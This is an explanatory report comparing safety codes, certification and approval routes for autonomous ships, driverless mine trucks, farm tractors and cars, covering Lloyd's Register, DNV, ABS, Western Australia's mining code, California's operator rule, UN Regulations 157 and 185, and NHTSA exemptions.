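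The whole sequence can be quick. According to MarineLink's *First Marine Vehicle Classed Using ABS Autonomous Guide* (2023), the ten-metre Saildrone Voyager, which collects ocean data, received approval in principle and full ABS class within the same year. ABS also classed the 20-metre Saildrone Surveyor in August 2025 (ABS, 2025). At that time ABS had rules for autonomous functions but still considered uncrewed vessels case by case, and it did not publish dedicated requirements for them until December 2026. Both vessels were therefore classed without a dedicated standard, although they came from a company with long experience of such craft.

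A published code doesn't guarantee quick certification. Lloyd's Register issued its code in February 2017, but the first certificate came more than three years later. It went to a 12-metre craft from the British builder SEA-KIT, which had worked with Lloyd's Register since early 2020, according to the trade journal JPT. Some of the gap may reflect a lack of applicants.

### How the main texts differ

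DNV's rules for Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) took effect in January 2025. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains that the rules cover navigation, engineering, safety and operations. For each function, the notation records where it is controlled from and whether it uses remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy. A ship could therefore have supervised autonomy for navigation while engineers ashore control its machinery.

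The rules combine functional requirements with two reviews. One examines the vessel and its concept of operations, and the other examines a particular technology, such as a collision-avoidance system. A supplier may be able to reuse the second review on another ship. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work for DNV, write that earlier case-by-case approvals led to inconsistent interpretations of safety and considerable extra engineering. This directly supports the claim that missing standards raise costs, but DNV sells the remedy, and they don't estimate the increase. They also concede that the industry still needs numerical performance measures, standard tests and clearer competency standards for remote operators.

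The new ABS requirements apply to surface vessels under 500 gross tons that normally operate with nobody aboard. Schuler (2026) reports in *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels* that they set goals and functional requirements for structure, machinery, autonomous and remote control, and fallback. Owners of vessels under 24 metres can choose independent certification instead of classification.

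Britain has two codes with similar names but very different legal force. The first is a voluntary code that an industry working group wrote for people who design, build and operate autonomous surface ships. RIB and HSC's *New Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Code* (2020) describes the 2019 edition, which has one part on conduct and another on practice. By 2023 the code had reached its seventh edition. The code covers safety management, training and maintenance, and recommends sensing and avoidance capabilities for different categories of vessel.

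The second is the government's workboat code. It is also subtitled a code of practice, but owners of new workboats have had to use it since 13 December 2023, according to *The Workboat Code Edition 3* (2023). An annex adds requirements for remotely operated craft.

| Text | Scope | Method | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Register code | Autonomous and remotely controlled craft, on or below the surface | Goals, with checks that depend on the level of integrity | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
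| DNV's AROS notations | Ships with autonomous or remotely controlled functions | Risk-based reviews and functional requirements | Apply when an owner seeks the notation |
| ABS requirements of December 2026 | Uncrewed surface vessels under 500 gross tons | Goals and functional requirements | Apply when an owner seeks ABS class or certification |
| British industry code | Mainly surface craft under 24 metres | Safety management and good practice | Voluntary |
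| British workboat code, Annex 2 | Remotely operated workboats under 24 metres | Specific equipment and procedures, with risk assessments | Statutory guidance that owners of new workboats must use |

An owner with a class certificate still needs a government's permission. Lloyd's Register designed its certificate partly to give flag states the evidence they need to grant an exemption, and James and colleagues advise agreeing at the start which checks the classification society and the flag state will each perform. The owner may have to meet two safety thresholds. DNV looks for safety at least equal to a conventional ship's, while the British exemption for small craft requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Rajabally and Wylie consider equivalence with a conventional ship less demanding but potentially harder to demonstrate.

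They also compared earlier texts from the industry group and four classification societies, and found patchy coverage and possibly inconsistent terms. An applicant moving between societies could not assume that the same heading covered the same equipment.

### When the control link fails

Suppose the ten-metre boat is working at 6 knots when its satellite link drops for two minutes. It would travel about 370 metres with nobody able to steer it.

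Lloyd's Register requires a remotely controlled vessel to warn the operator as it nears the limit of its operating range, and to enter a safe state automatically if it passes that limit. That rule would not help here if the boat were well within range. Under another rule, a serious malfunction of the control system must trigger a safe state, so the builder and the surveyor would have to agree whether two minutes of silence counts as a serious malfunction. For autonomous vessels, the builder is to maintain the link as far as reasonably practicable under the code. If the vessel departs from normal operation, it must enter a safe state and help people locate and recover it.

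*Workboat Code 3* requires the owner to assess how long the boat can safely go without contact in its intended area and submit that period for the regulator's approval. If the approved period were 60 seconds, a boat that lost contact for about two minutes would have to enter its safe state about halfway through, perhaps by slowing down, holding position or sounding a warning. The log must record when and where the signal failed, and for how long.

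The boat also needs a second communication system. If the first fails, the operator must still be able to locate the boat, order it into a safe state, respond to critical alarms and switch on the lights that signal to other ships that it is not under command. The regulator may accept a single control link on a boat too small to carry two. Before the boat enters service, the owner must show that it responds correctly and in time, at every intended distance and in all intended weather.

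A surveyor could test the boat under either code by cutting the link at sea and timing the response. The British code requires the owner to choose a response period and defend it, and the approved period would be the pass mark. Under the Lloyd's Register code, the verification plan would have to set the pass mark. Neither code specifies a number of seconds, which is reasonable because 60 seconds may be harmless in an empty bay but dangerous in a harbour entrance.

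The codes differ more on collision avoidance. Lloyd's Register requires the vessel to detect and avoid other vessels day and night, in all weather. Under the British annex, the remote operator is the lookout and must have a forward view of at least 225 degrees and be able to monitor all 360 degrees, which a surveyor can measure. The annex covers only remote operation, so if software rather than the operator avoids other vessels, the regulator may have to consider the boat case by case.

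### When the client pays the assessor

Critics have long objected that classification societies, like flag states, compete for business from the owners and builders they judge, which may reward leniency. The risk seems greater for autonomous vessels, because outsiders cannot easily check the choice between a medium and a high integrity level.

Societies also help develop some of the concepts they assess. Naval Today's *DNV, Fassmer link up on autonomous naval vessels* (2026) reports an agreement between DNV and the German shipbuilder Fassmer to "jointly develop and classify" uncrewed vessels, aiming for approval in principle. In June 2026 ABS joined a shipowner, a shipbuilder and a software company to study leaving a large ore carrier's bridge empty on the open ocean. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), ABS will review the concept independently,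 and all four parties will then refine it.

The argument for involving surveyors early is that it makes vessels safer. A surveyor who questions a single point of failure at the design stage can save the builder an expensive change later. Classification societies also need practical experience to write sensible rules, and DNV says working with Fassmer improves its own risk analysis. Societies have reputations to protect, and flag states can reject their conclusions. James and colleagues report that Lloyd's Register had other staff independently review each case for certification.

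These safeguards have limits. Colleagues in the same company share its commercial interests, and a flag state without software expertise may have to rely on the society. The Lloyd's Register code also disclaims liability to anyone who has not signed a contract with the company, so a fishing crew hit by a certified boat could not count on compensation from the society. However, neither cooperation agreement is evidence that a society has lowered its standards.

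More disclosure would make leniency easier to detect. ABS already rates how serious a failure of each autonomous function would be and records the rating on the class certificate. A flag state can compare those ratings across similar vessels and question an unusually low one. Comparing them with another society's ratings would be harder until the societies agree on what the ratings mean.

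## Driverless mine trucks and driverless tractors

Surveyors of small uncrewed boats often rely on a person who can step in and stop the vessel. Mines and farms can also keep people out of the machine's way. Mining companies in Western Australia were using driverless haul trucks before the state had written any guidance on them. A California workplace rule from the 1970s requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm machinery, and in December 2026 it still kept driverless tractors out of most fields where people were working.

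### The Western Australian code and its legal force

In September 2015 Western Australia's mining minister approved a code of practice for driverless mining machines, the first in the world according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY*. The state's mine safety Act did not specifically cover these machines, as PACE Today's *WA launches world first autonomous safety codes* explains, so the regulator set out how the Act's general duties applied to them. Drafting took 18 months, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Safety first with world-leading autonomous code*, and mine operators and equipment makers sat on the working group.

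Mining companies were using driverless trucks in Western Australia before the state published a code of practice for them. The code, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), notes that many large companies had taken part in pilot projects in the state for years and were already moving the machines into production. By 2022, the data company GlobalData had counted about 700 driverless haul trucks in Australia, out of a little over 1,000 worldwide.

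The code uses "must" for existing legal requirements and "should" for recommendations. As an approved code, it can serve as evidence in court, and an inspector may cite it when ordering a mine to fix a problem or stop work. A company may choose another method if the result is at least as safe.

Government web pages differ on which law Western Australia's code of practice for autonomous mining relates to. In March 2022, a new work health and safety law replaced the 1994 Act's safety duties for mines. The regulator's page, WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, still cited the 1994 Act in February 2025. However, *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, a listing on ABLIS, a government website for businesses, presents the code as a way to comply with the newer law.

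Under the 1994 Act, a company planning a mine had to send the regulator a project management plan. Adding driverless machines to an existing mine counted as a substantial change and required an addendum. The code lists what this plan should contain, including how the system works, where it will run, what happens when part of it fails, which standards it meets, and how the company will train people and investigate failures. Unlike the reef-robot teams, a mining company therefore knew what information the regulator wanted.

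### What the code asks of a mine

Before it decides to automate, the company should assess the risks with help from the system's designers, control-room staff, safety representatives and emergency crews. One method the code suggests is a hazard and operability study, in which a team examines a system part by part to identify what could deviate from the design and what would happen as a result. The company should prefer controls that remove a danger, such as a separate road, over controls that depend on people following instructions.

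The main safety control is to keep driverless machines apart from people and other vehicles. The machines work inside a marked autonomous area with controlled entry points, signs and some protection around the perimeter. Planners should think early about where to put fuel bays, workshops and lunch rooms, because badly placed facilities give people a reason to cross the trucks' path. They should also consider separate roads for light vehicles. The mine needs a procedure for switching an area between manned and driverless work, and a way to shut down the machines or isolate part of the area in an emergency. Rescuers should understand the system before they go in, and may need an escort from the mining team.

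Change management covers more than software, because a new road, an outdated survey or a different working practice can also make a safe system dangerous. The company should approve each change beforehand, restrict who can make it, record it and run acceptance tests afterwards. This is more practical than bringing in an outside surveyor for every update, which a literal reading of the Lloyd's Register code for vessels would require. But the regulator then depends on the company to recognise which changes matter.

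Workers must be competent in the tasks they are given, and the mine must document how it assessed their competence, but the code does not require a particular qualification. It asks for awareness training for everyone on site, so that even people who never work with the trucks know what the trucks might do. It also expects builders to give operators performance specifications and information about remaining risks.

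The rules on incident reports are unusually specific. A mine must report a truck that fails to stop, moves without the all-clear, or leaves its designated area because of a malfunction, but not one that fails to start on command. A near miss with an oncoming vehicle may also be reportable. These categories let the regulator count failures of driverless machines separately.

The code's acceptance criterion is that driverless trucks are at least as safe as a manned operation could reasonably be, even if communications fail. It gives no figure for this level of safety. The criterion is close to the loose test that AMSA applies to autonomous vessels, but comparing with manned operations is easier in a mine because many companies have run manned trucks of similar size on the same kind of road and have records of what went wrong.

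### The collision at Jimblebar

In 2014 a driverless haul truck at BHP Billiton's Jimblebar iron ore mine ran into a water cart with a driver aboard. According to the Canadian Mining Journal, the driver did not know that the truck would turn into the cart's path, and the truck was going too fast to avoid the collision. The driver had minor injuries.

The collision shows which parts of the code would have mattered, but it is not evidence that the code failed, because the code was not yet in force.

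A total ban on manned vehicles in the autonomous area would have prevented the accident, but the code calls for separation only "where possible". Mines have to water their roads to keep the dust down, and in 2014 the watering vehicle had a driver. Where vehicles are not separated, the code relies on traffic rules and training for people who enter the area. These might have told the driver where the truck was going, but the code does not specify how, and it does not require a display in the cab that shows each truck's intended route.

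The code also lists lower speed as a control. Suppose a truck needs one second to detect an obstacle and then slows by two metres per second every second. It needs about 42 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour, but only about 13 metres from 20. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance by more than two-thirds, but it also reduces the tonnes moved per shift. Each mine has to decide how to balance stopping distance against output, since the code sets no speed limit and no minimum detection distance.

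Collisions continued after 2015. In February 2019 a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into another parked driverless truck, injuring nobody. Keeping people away from driverless trucks does not stop the trucks from hitting each other, but it means that collisions usually damage trucks rather than injure people.

### ISO 17757 and functional safety

The mining code did not have to cover every technical requirement, because while the working group was drafting it, an ISO committee was preparing ISO 17757, a safety standard for autonomous earth-moving machines. The two groups held a joint workshop in September 2014 to keep their documents consistent. ISO published the standard in 2017 and revised it in 2019. It deals mainly with the machine and its control system, whereas the code deals with a mining company's duties to its workers. A builder can therefore design one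 truck to ISO 17757 for mines in several countries, but each mine still has to plan its own roads, entry points and training.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group, an international body of mining companies and suppliers, added a guideline on functional safety in 2020. Functional safety is the assurance that a system's safety-critical parts, such as obstacle detection and automatic braking, reduce risk enough. The voluntary guideline explains how builders and mines can apply existing standards, such as IEC 61508 on safety-related electronics, throughout a system's life. Under the Western Australian code, how reliable each safety function must be depends on the risk assessment, so two mines could set different requirements for the same truck.

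The mining code spread abroad most clearly through the joint work with ISO, and within Australia it also reached farming. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021), which covers driverless farm machinery, acknowledges the mining code, and the same state department supported the farm code. Five manufacturers, including John Deere, CNH and Kubota, contributed to it.

### California's operator rule

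In California, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board writes workplace safety rules, and Cal/OSHA enforces them. Section 3441(b) of those rules requires an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment. The requirement dates from 1977, according to Hampton's *California to Revisit Ban on Driverless Tractors*.

Accounts of the rule's purpose differ. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes it as a measure against rollovers and drivers jumping off moving machines. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA official defends driverless tractor ban before stepping down* traces it to driverless tomato harvesters that followed the furrows of a field. If the second account is right, the rule's writers did have a driverless machine in mind, though presumably a crude one that could not detect people, and the common complaint that they never imagined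 one is only half true.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | The board denies a petition from equipment manufacturers |
| June 2022 | The board denies a petition from Monarch Tractor |
| 2024 | Cal/OSHA confirms that driverless machines may work where no workers are in danger; the board decides to set up an advisory committee |
| November 2025 | The board discusses its staff's options and adopts none |
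| September 2026 | A state labour bill leaves out a compromise on the rule |
| 1 December 2026 | The date set for a new stakeholder meeting |

The first petition, from the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, would have let operators work away from the machine if they followed the manufacturer's instructions. In practice, each manufacturer would have set the safety requirements for its own product. Cal/OSHA visited two sites, consulted experts and found very little data on the equipment's safety. Another difficulty was that automated farm machines take almost limitless forms, from a robotic milker that cows approach on their own to a grain cart that follows a combine harvester (Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, 2019). The board's staff drew up eight topics for an advisory committee, but the board denied the petition.

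### Monarch's thousand hours

In the second petition, Monarch, which makes electric tractors that can run with or without a driver, offered more safeguards. It proposed signs at every entrance, emergency stop buttons on the outside of the tractor, a system to keep the tractor inside the field, and sensors to detect people. The tractor would have to stop completely before anyone came within seven feet. Monarch also proposed a trial in stages. The technology would first run for 500 hours or one year with an operator aboard, then for another 500 hours, covering all four seasons, with a remote operator on site. Any close call or accident would prevent it from moving to the next stage.

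This was a real acceptance criterion, but a weak one. By the formula for failure-free trials, 1,000 hours without a close call are compatible with a rate as high as one every 333 hours, or about one every eight weeks for a tractor that works 40 hours a week. Injuries would be rarer than close calls, but the petition gave no way to estimate how much rarer.

The seven-foot rule is also harder to meet than it appears. If a tractor moving at five kilometres an hour takes two seconds to stop after its sensors detect someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second, it may have to detect that person from about eight metres away. That is easy in an open field, but in a vineyard a worker could step out from behind the vines much closer than that. The petition also did not specify how often the sensors might miss someone or how to test them.

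Cal/OSHA concluded that there were too few data to show that an autonomous tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. Staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, however, thought the rule could be clearer about new technology and recommended an advisory committee to discuss, among other things, benchmarks for detecting people. In the proposed decision, the board sided with Cal/OSHA and called rulemaking premature. Oitzman (2022) reported in *Calif.'s ongoing ban of autonomous tractors a major setback* that the vote was four to three.

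Missing standards played a secondary part in both refusals. The main reason each time was a lack of safety data, which a better-drafted rule could not have supplied. The staff also looked for a standard that might replace the human operator. They found ISO 18497:2018, which sets out design principles for highly automated farm machines, and noted both times that it provided no specific benchmarks. If it had contained a tested detection requirement, the board could have adopted that requirement, and Monarch would have known what to measure.

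### Hours without an accident count

California's rule also made the data harder to collect. Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture* reports a concern that the rule would prevent the trials needed to justify changing it. The legal workaround was a temporary experimental variance, which lets a company depart from a rule to gather evidence. Monarch obtained one after two years of planning and discussion with Cal/OSHA.

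The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture (SAFER AG) Workshop* (2024) cites a 2023 count of more than 500 autonomous farm machines in 40 countries, with over 350,000 hours of use. If anyone could show that nobody had suffered a serious injury in those hours, the serious injury rate would very probably be below one in 117,000 hours. That would be far better evidence than Monarch's proposed trial, even though the hours come from different kinds of machine.

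Accident reporting systems do not separate autonomous tractors from ordinary ones, so the California committee found almost no injury data, at home or abroad. Local officials may not know which machines are in use. The Mendocino Voice reports that the agriculture office in Mendocino County, a wine-growing area, keeps no inventory of this equipment and could identify only one deployment with confidence. Western Australia's mining code set out separate incident categories for driverless machines in 2015. A similar reporting scheme for farms would not have required agreement on sensors or test methods.

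### From the committee to December 2026

The advisory committee included growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and regulators. After three meetings, one of them with a field demonstration, the staff presented four options:

- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines to work among people;
- require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing, loosely following California's rules for driverless cars;
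- require Cal/OSHA to approve every self-propelled autonomous machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses;
- take no new action and rely on variances.

Farm groups criticized the approval schemes as too slow. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) estimated that an approach based on the driverless-car rules could take close to a decade, but its *California Advocacy* (2025) does not show how AEM reached that figure. An investor told the board that start-ups that raise money every 18 months could not survive a wait of a year or more for a permit. Growers argued that the machines protect workers from rollovers and pesticides. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables, said that autonomous tractors had raised productivity and reduced back-breaking work. This testimony is useful evidence of the benefits but provides little information about how often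 the machines endanger someone.

Labour also had little data to support its case. Rob Carrion, who represented Operating Engineers Local 3 on the committee, wanted more information on incidents and near misses before the state decided. Some of the opposition had little to do with safety, and at a hearing in March 2023 board members raised concerns about job losses. A better standard for detecting people would not address those concerns, and might add to them by making driverless tractors easier to deploy.

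Accounts of the November 2025 meeting differ in emphasis. The manufacturers say the board declined to vote and told the committee to find a faster solution. Agri-Pulse reports that the chair described the staff's report as purely informational and promised no quick decision. The California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026) describes how the farm lobby then turned to the governor's office and legislative leaders. This produced a compromise, but the legislature left it out of the intended bill, according to the bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats*.

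The board then scheduled an all-day stakeholder meeting for 1 December 2026. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* still listed the rules under consideration as "TBD".

Cal/OSHA has accepted since 2024 that driverless machines may work where no employee is in the danger zone, so the Farm Bureau overstates slightly when it calls California the only state to prohibit this equipment. This allowance is more useful in a large empty field than in a vineyard at harvest, when workers are nearby.

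### How far ISO 18497 now fills the gap

ISO replaced the 2018 edition of ISO 18497 with a four-part standard in 2024. Part 1 covers design principles and vocabulary, Part 2 systems that protect people and obstacles, Part 3 the zones in which autonomous machines operate, and Part 4 verification and validation. The new standard fits the questions that California's staff asked in 2022 much better than the 2018 edition did, particularly those about detecting people, staying inside the field and testing the equipment.

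Several of the staff's other questions concern the employer rather than the machine. Someone has to decide who supervises the tractor, how workers will know it is running, and who checks the sensors after a dusty week. An ISO standard can specify what a designer's obstacle-protection system should achieve, but it cannot impose a legal duty on a farm supervisor. The mining code covers many of these matters for mines, and the Australian grain industry's code is meant to do the same for farms.

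The new parts are also voluntary. In 2025 the California staff found no binding safety rules specific to self-propelled autonomous farm equipment in the guidelines and standards they reviewed. The Farm Bureau wants the board to let machines that meet international standards operate among workers. The board could do this by citing ISO 18497 in its rule, but it would first have to decide whether the standard's design principles and validation methods are enough or whether to add a minimum detection rate.

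### What made the difference

Companies were already using driverless trucks when the mining code appeared, so it deserves less credit for their introduction than its reputation suggests. It probably helped later mines more, by setting out what a project plan should contain and how to report failures. It is hard to judge how much safer the code made mines without incident counts and working hours from before and after 2015.

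Mines can control access more easily than farms, and this difference matters more than whether the land is private. A mining company can put a gate on the autonomous area, train everyone who enters and discipline anyone who ignores the rules. A vegetable farm may need pickers in the same rows as the machine, and some of them may work for a contractor and arrive that morning. Devitt and colleagues point to mining on remote private land as a setting for some of Australia's most sophisticated robots, but private land doesn't explain the contrast, since a Californian vineyard is private too.

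Large operators help because safety at a mine depends on expensive support for the trucks, including a reliable wireless network, a control room and specialist staff. Large operators are also easier to regulate. Growers warned that Cal/OSHA could not cope with hundreds of applications from dozens of manufacturers and start-ups. The operators' long safety records are a weaker explanation, since those records came mostly from manned mining. One of the largest companies also had the collision at Jimblebar the year before the code appeared.

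The law already in place probably mattered most. Western Australia's law set general duties and provided for the regulator to review a plan, but it had no specific provision for driverless trucks, so companies could start before there was a code. California had a specific requirement that a driverless tractor could not meet, and anyone who wanted to change it had to produce the evidence first.

Evidence from other American states supports this explanation. *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*, in the Western Livestock Journal, quotes the chief executive of Agtonomy, which makes driverless systems for tractors, as saying, "In every other state, we operate freely". The Center for Digital Agriculture's *Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture (SAFER AG) Workshop* (2026) reports that driverless tractors farmed more than a million acres in North America in the spring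 of 2026, three times the figure for 2025. Other states had the same gaps in standards as California, so those gaps cannot alone explain California's delay. Rapid adoption elsewhere does not prove that the tractors are safe around people, and the acreage figure is little help in judging their safety without separate accident records.

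## Driverless cars: United Nations rules and American exemptions

California's tractor rule has a counterpart in American car standards, which require a brake pedal and mirrors. A company that leaves these out normally needs a federal exemption, but one that keeps them can let software do all the driving without federal approval. In Germany, Japan and other countries that use United Nations vehicle rules, an authority has to approve the automated driving itself before the car goes on sale. When there is no standard for automated driving, the UN system therefore tends to keep such a car off the road, while the American system tends to allow it.

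### Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping

Governments agree on UN vehicle regulations at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). When one country grants type approval under a regulation, the other countries that apply it accept that approval. Regulation 157 was the first to cover a system that steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane without the driver's constant supervision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the original version applied to highways at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, which in practice meant traffic jams. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, and the UN's treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

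The driver has to stay in the seat, belted and able to take over. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take control. If the driver doesn't respond, there are normally at least ten seconds before the car begins to slow to a stop with its hazard lights on. A recorder logs when the system was on and when it signalled for a handover, so that investigators can tell whether the driver or the system was driving.

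Unlike the codes for ships and mines, the regulation also gives figures for how well the machine must perform. Suppose a slower vehicle cuts in at a steady speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The car must avoid a collision if

T > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where T is the time to collision in seconds as the other vehicle enters the lane, and v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 6 is a rate of braking in metres per second squared. Braking at that rate removes the speed difference over v²/12 metres, a distance the car would otherwise cover in v/12 seconds. The other 0.35 seconds allows for delay before full braking.

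If the car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and the other vehicle at 20, v is 11.1 metres per second and the threshold is about 1.28 seconds, or a gap of about 14 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in 15 metres ahead and the car hits it, the car fails. At 10 metres a collision may be unavoidable, but the system must not switch itself off. The MASS Code leaves acceptance criteria of this kind to each flag state.

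### How an authority tests the system

The UNECE text has one annex for an audit and another for physical tests. The manufacturer first explains how the system works, what could go wrong and how the design deals with each fault. Assessors acting for the approval authority check this analysis and the process behind it. They then test on a track whether the car stays in its lane, stops for a stationary vehicle or a pedestrian target, and copes with vehicles cutting in. In one test, the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle. The assessors also observe the car in real traffic.

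A few successful track tests are weak evidence about rare failures, so the audit matters a great deal. Another annex gives guidance on critical traffic situations, including a model of an attentive human driver that helps distinguish preventable collisions from unavoidable ones.

Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved the first system under the regulation, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in December 2021, less than eleven months after the regulation took effect. This is one of the clearer examples of missing standards delaying approval, because the authority previously had no ordinary route for approving such a system. However, Japan had approved a similar system in the Honda Legend under its national rules in November 2020, so a government willing to write its own rule did not have to wait for the UN.

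GlobalAutoRegs records that Germany proposed raising the regulation's speed limit from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour in September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect. The higher limit came into force in January 2023. The drafters had also restricted the first version to passenger cars so they could finish on time.

### The wider regulation of 2026

Regulation 157 covers one function and relies on a driver as a backup. A broader UN regulation covers automated driving systems, the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving, including in vehicles with no driver. The World Forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and is numbered 185 in the final amendments listed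 by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). If it took effect seven months after adoption, as Regulation 157 did, it would do so in January 2027.

A manufacturer has to provide several kinds of evidence:

- **Safety management.** Auditors examine how the company manages safety throughout the system's life, from design to withdrawal from service.
- **Safety case.** It has to cover the whole task of driving.
- **Tests.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads.
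- **Reports from service.** After sale, the company monitors the vehicles and reports specified events to the authority.

UN News (2026) adds that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. Australia's test sites had no agreed rule on how much weight to give simulated hours. The UN regulation at least requires the manufacturer to justify the simulator before relying on its results.

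The overall criterion is less exact than the cut-in formula. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft that a UN working party approved in January 2026 required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". In March, Japan's representative told the World Forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

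The drafters had good reason for this change, because the hazards of city driving are much harder to list in advance than those of a motorway traffic jam. But as with the MASS Code, authorities may judge the same evidence differently. Because countries accept one another's approvals, a manufacturer could apply to the authority it expects to be most lenient. UN officials have drafted guidance with examples, which may reduce the differences but adds no obligations.

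A parallel global technical regulation is also meant for countries outside the type-approval system, including the United States. It has similar contents but does not bind manufacturers directly. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country would have to implement it through its own rulemaking.

### American self-certification

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves the car before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes those standards, can investigate later and order a recall. CSIS's *Driving the Future of AV Regulations* notes that the first standards took effect in 1968 and were written on the assumption that a car has a driver. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) then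 controlled, paid for this think-tank paper.

The American braking standard requires a pedal, and the visibility standard requires mirrors. Other requirements apply only to vehicles with a particular feature. Nuro, a Californian company, built a delivery vehicle with no seats, and an association of state vehicle officials argued that it needed an exemption from the seat-belt rule. NHTSA disagreed because the rule requires a belt at each seating position, and the vehicle had no seating positions. Manufacturers therefore have some room to argue that a standard does not apply to their design.

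A manufacturer whose vehicle does not comply can petition NHTSA for a temporary exemption. The law provides four grounds, including economic hardship and the field evaluation of low-emission vehicles, and NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, relied on the ground that compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Exemptions for vehicles like Zoox's last up to two years and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months.

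### The petitions and how long they took

NHTSA received Nuro's petition on 23 October 2018 and granted it on 11 February 2020. GM's first petition was for a car based on the Chevrolet Bolt. NHTSA spent 15 months on it before asking for public comment, according to Just Auto's *Cruise to seek US regulatory approval for hands-free driving*, and GM withdrew it in 2020. GM filed a second petition on 17 February 2022 for the Origin, a van-sized robotaxi with seats facing each other and no steering wheel (Federal Register, 2022). Zoox applied on 22 August 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), and received its exemption on 31 July 2026.

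| Petitioner and vehicle | Filed | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, Bolt-based car | January 2018 | GM withdrew it in 2020 | No decision |
| Nuro, R2X delivery vehicle | 23 October 2018 | NHTSA granted it on 11 February 2020 | Nearly 16 months |
| Ford, automated vehicle | July 2021 | Ford withdrew it | No decision |
| GM and Cruise, Origin | 17 February 2022 | GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024 | No decision after 29 months |
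| Zoox, robotaxi | 22 August 2025 | NHTSA granted it from 31 July 2026 | Just over 11 months |

Nuro had the simplest case, but the decision still took more than a year. Its R2X carried only cargo, had a top speed of 25 miles an hour and, as a low-speed vehicle, had to meet only one standard. Nuro wanted to omit the mirrors and the approved windshield, and to keep the rear camera on when the vehicle was moving forwards.

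The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the mirror rule assumes a human who looks in the mirror and reacts. It wanted Nuro to prove that the software would respond as well as a person. NHTSA replied in *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) that the law required it to compare an exempted R2X with a compliant R2X. Both would use the same driving software, so its quality did not affect the comparison. The agency left open whether the software might matter for a vehicle that needed many more exemptions.

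Zoox needed NHTSA to exempt its robotaxi from parts of eight standards. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency wrote that no performance requirements existed for a system that replaces a human driver. It also said it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety from that system when deciding on an exemption. NHTSA could compare the robotaxi's stopping distance with that of a car with a brake pedal, but it had no standard for whether the software would detect a cyclist.

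The lack of such a standard cannot explain why Zoox received a decision in 11 months while GM waited 29 months without getting one, because the standard was missing in both cases. Zoox also needed exemptions from more standards than GM did. NHTSA's priorities seem to have mattered more. Zoox had a longer history with the agency than the table suggests, because it had previously certified its vehicles itself. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox defended that certification but acknowledged the agency's view that the standards required hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors.

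Safety concerns may explain part of the wait for the Origin. In September 2023 Cruise said it was days away from approval. A month later, one of its robotaxis hit and dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, and California banned the company's driverless taxis, according to The Daily Upside's *GM Pulls the Plug on Driverless, Brake Pedal-Less, Steering Wheel-Less Robotaxi*. But the petition had already been waiting for more than 19 months when the crash happened.

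Benzinga's *GM's Cruise Abandons Pedal-Less Origin Autonomous Vehicle* (2024) reports that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, gave regulatory uncertainty as a reason for dropping the Origin. She also mentioned that its replacement, a conventional Bolt, would cost much less per vehicle. The exemption process had delayed Cruise, and the Bolt needed no exemption, but GM still stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

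### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 NHTSA extended its exemption programme for research and demonstrations, which had covered only imported vehicles, to American-built ones. Zoox received the first exemption for American-built vehicles on 6 August 2025, according to NHTSA (2025). The exemption covered only vehicles on an agreed list and barred paid rides, so Zoox applied for a commercial exemption about two weeks later.

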